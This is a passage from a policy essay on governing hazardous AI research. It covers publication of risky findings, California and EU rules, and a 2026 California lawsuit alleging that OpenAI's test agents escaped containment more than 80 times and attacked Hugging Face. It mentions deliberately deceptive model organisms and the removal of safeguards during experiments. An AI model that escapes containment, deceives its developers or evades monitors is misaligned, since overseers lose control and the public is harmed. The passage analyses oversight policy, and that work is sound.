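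The conflict is real when the evidence itself would help an attacker. A full transcript of an agent leaving a sandbox is the best proof of how it escaped, but it also shows others how to repeat the escape. Maiwald and colleagues' finding that people can undo data filtering with few resources could likewise help an attacker, but developers who rely on such filters need to know it.

It seems right to publish findings by default and to require anyone who wants to withhold something to justify it. The team should say what it has withheld and why, let a vetted outsider check it, and set a date to reconsider. This would also make it harder for a company to use hazard as an excuse for withholding results that may embarrass it but wouldn't help anyone attack a computer, such as the number of times its agents got out of a test environment.

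### What the law reaches

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies mainly to large companies that train the most capable models. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report certain incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from using models internally. The law therefore covers some work on models that companies never release, but it does not require them to get approval before running an experiment.

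Its list of reportable incidents makes an exception for some research. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around the company's controls if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception would normally cover a model organism made deceptive on purpose. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify under that heading.

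In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, and signatories commit to assessing severe risks, securing weights and reporting serious incidents. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts most testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A sealed model organism would probably be exempt, while an agent with access to the public internet might not be.

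Older laws may matter more for research accidents. On 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

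The complaint objects to OpenAI's removal of safeguards during experiments, which should concern anyone who does elicitation. A ruling that this choice alone was negligent would discourage useful tests. But the complaint also alleges poor containment and missing monitors, and a team that removed safeguards on a sealed, monitored network would have a much better defence.

The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by breaking its own published policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that those policies include the monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If this argument succeeds, companies' voluntary promises will be easier to enforce. Companies could respond by promising less, which is a reason for lawmakers to set a minimum.

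Any penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would barely notice. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, it would be $88 million. A court order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than either sum.

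Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Other laboratories have certainly had similar incidents, which supports common rules for all of them but is a weak defence of any one company's containment.

Barmann adds that Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic support one. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks,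 an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

For hazardous research, the most useful parts are the resident evaluators and the power to block training, because both could work before harm occurs. Their effect would depend heavily on the definition of risky training. Fine-tuning a finished model to deceive people takes far less computing power than building it, so a rule based only on the size of a training run would miss most model organisms.

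### Who escapes every gate

An independent researcher can download an open-weight model, rent a few chips and post the results under a false name without a grant, employer or publisher. California's law targets companies that train very large models. Under European guidance from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Laws against hacking still apply to everyone, but authorities usually enforce them after the damage is done.

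GovAI uses the term "grey zone" for hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that work with dangerous biological materials at the margins of the usual safety rules. Their intentions are harmless or unclear. Independent AI researchers are in a similar position but need even less equipment.

Strict review requirements could push some researchers to work without grants. Review takes up a larger share of a small project's budget: £10,000 of staff time is a fifth of a £50,000 grant but only 1% of a £1 million one. A small team might reasonably decide to do without both the grant and the review.

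However, the most hazardous work is the least likely to move, because it needs models that outsiders do not have. Nobody could reproduce Hacker-Opus, for example, without access to such a model. Most fine-tunes of freely available models rate low, and a one-page form would give their makers little reason to leave. The exceptions deserve more attention. Someone with secret biological data could teach a public model something new, and someone with Kimi K3.1 Pro and an open internet connection could run an unmonitored hacking test on live systems.

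Funders cannot compel independent researchers to accept review, so they have to offer something in return, such as computing time, a sealed test environment or help from a security engineer. Developers can offer vetted access to stronger models. GovAI proposes such an exchange for biology, in which users would need biosafety certification or similar assurances to get managed access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. Such an offer will attract people only while the restricted model is clearly better than the free ones, and in hacking, that lead has recently been only months.
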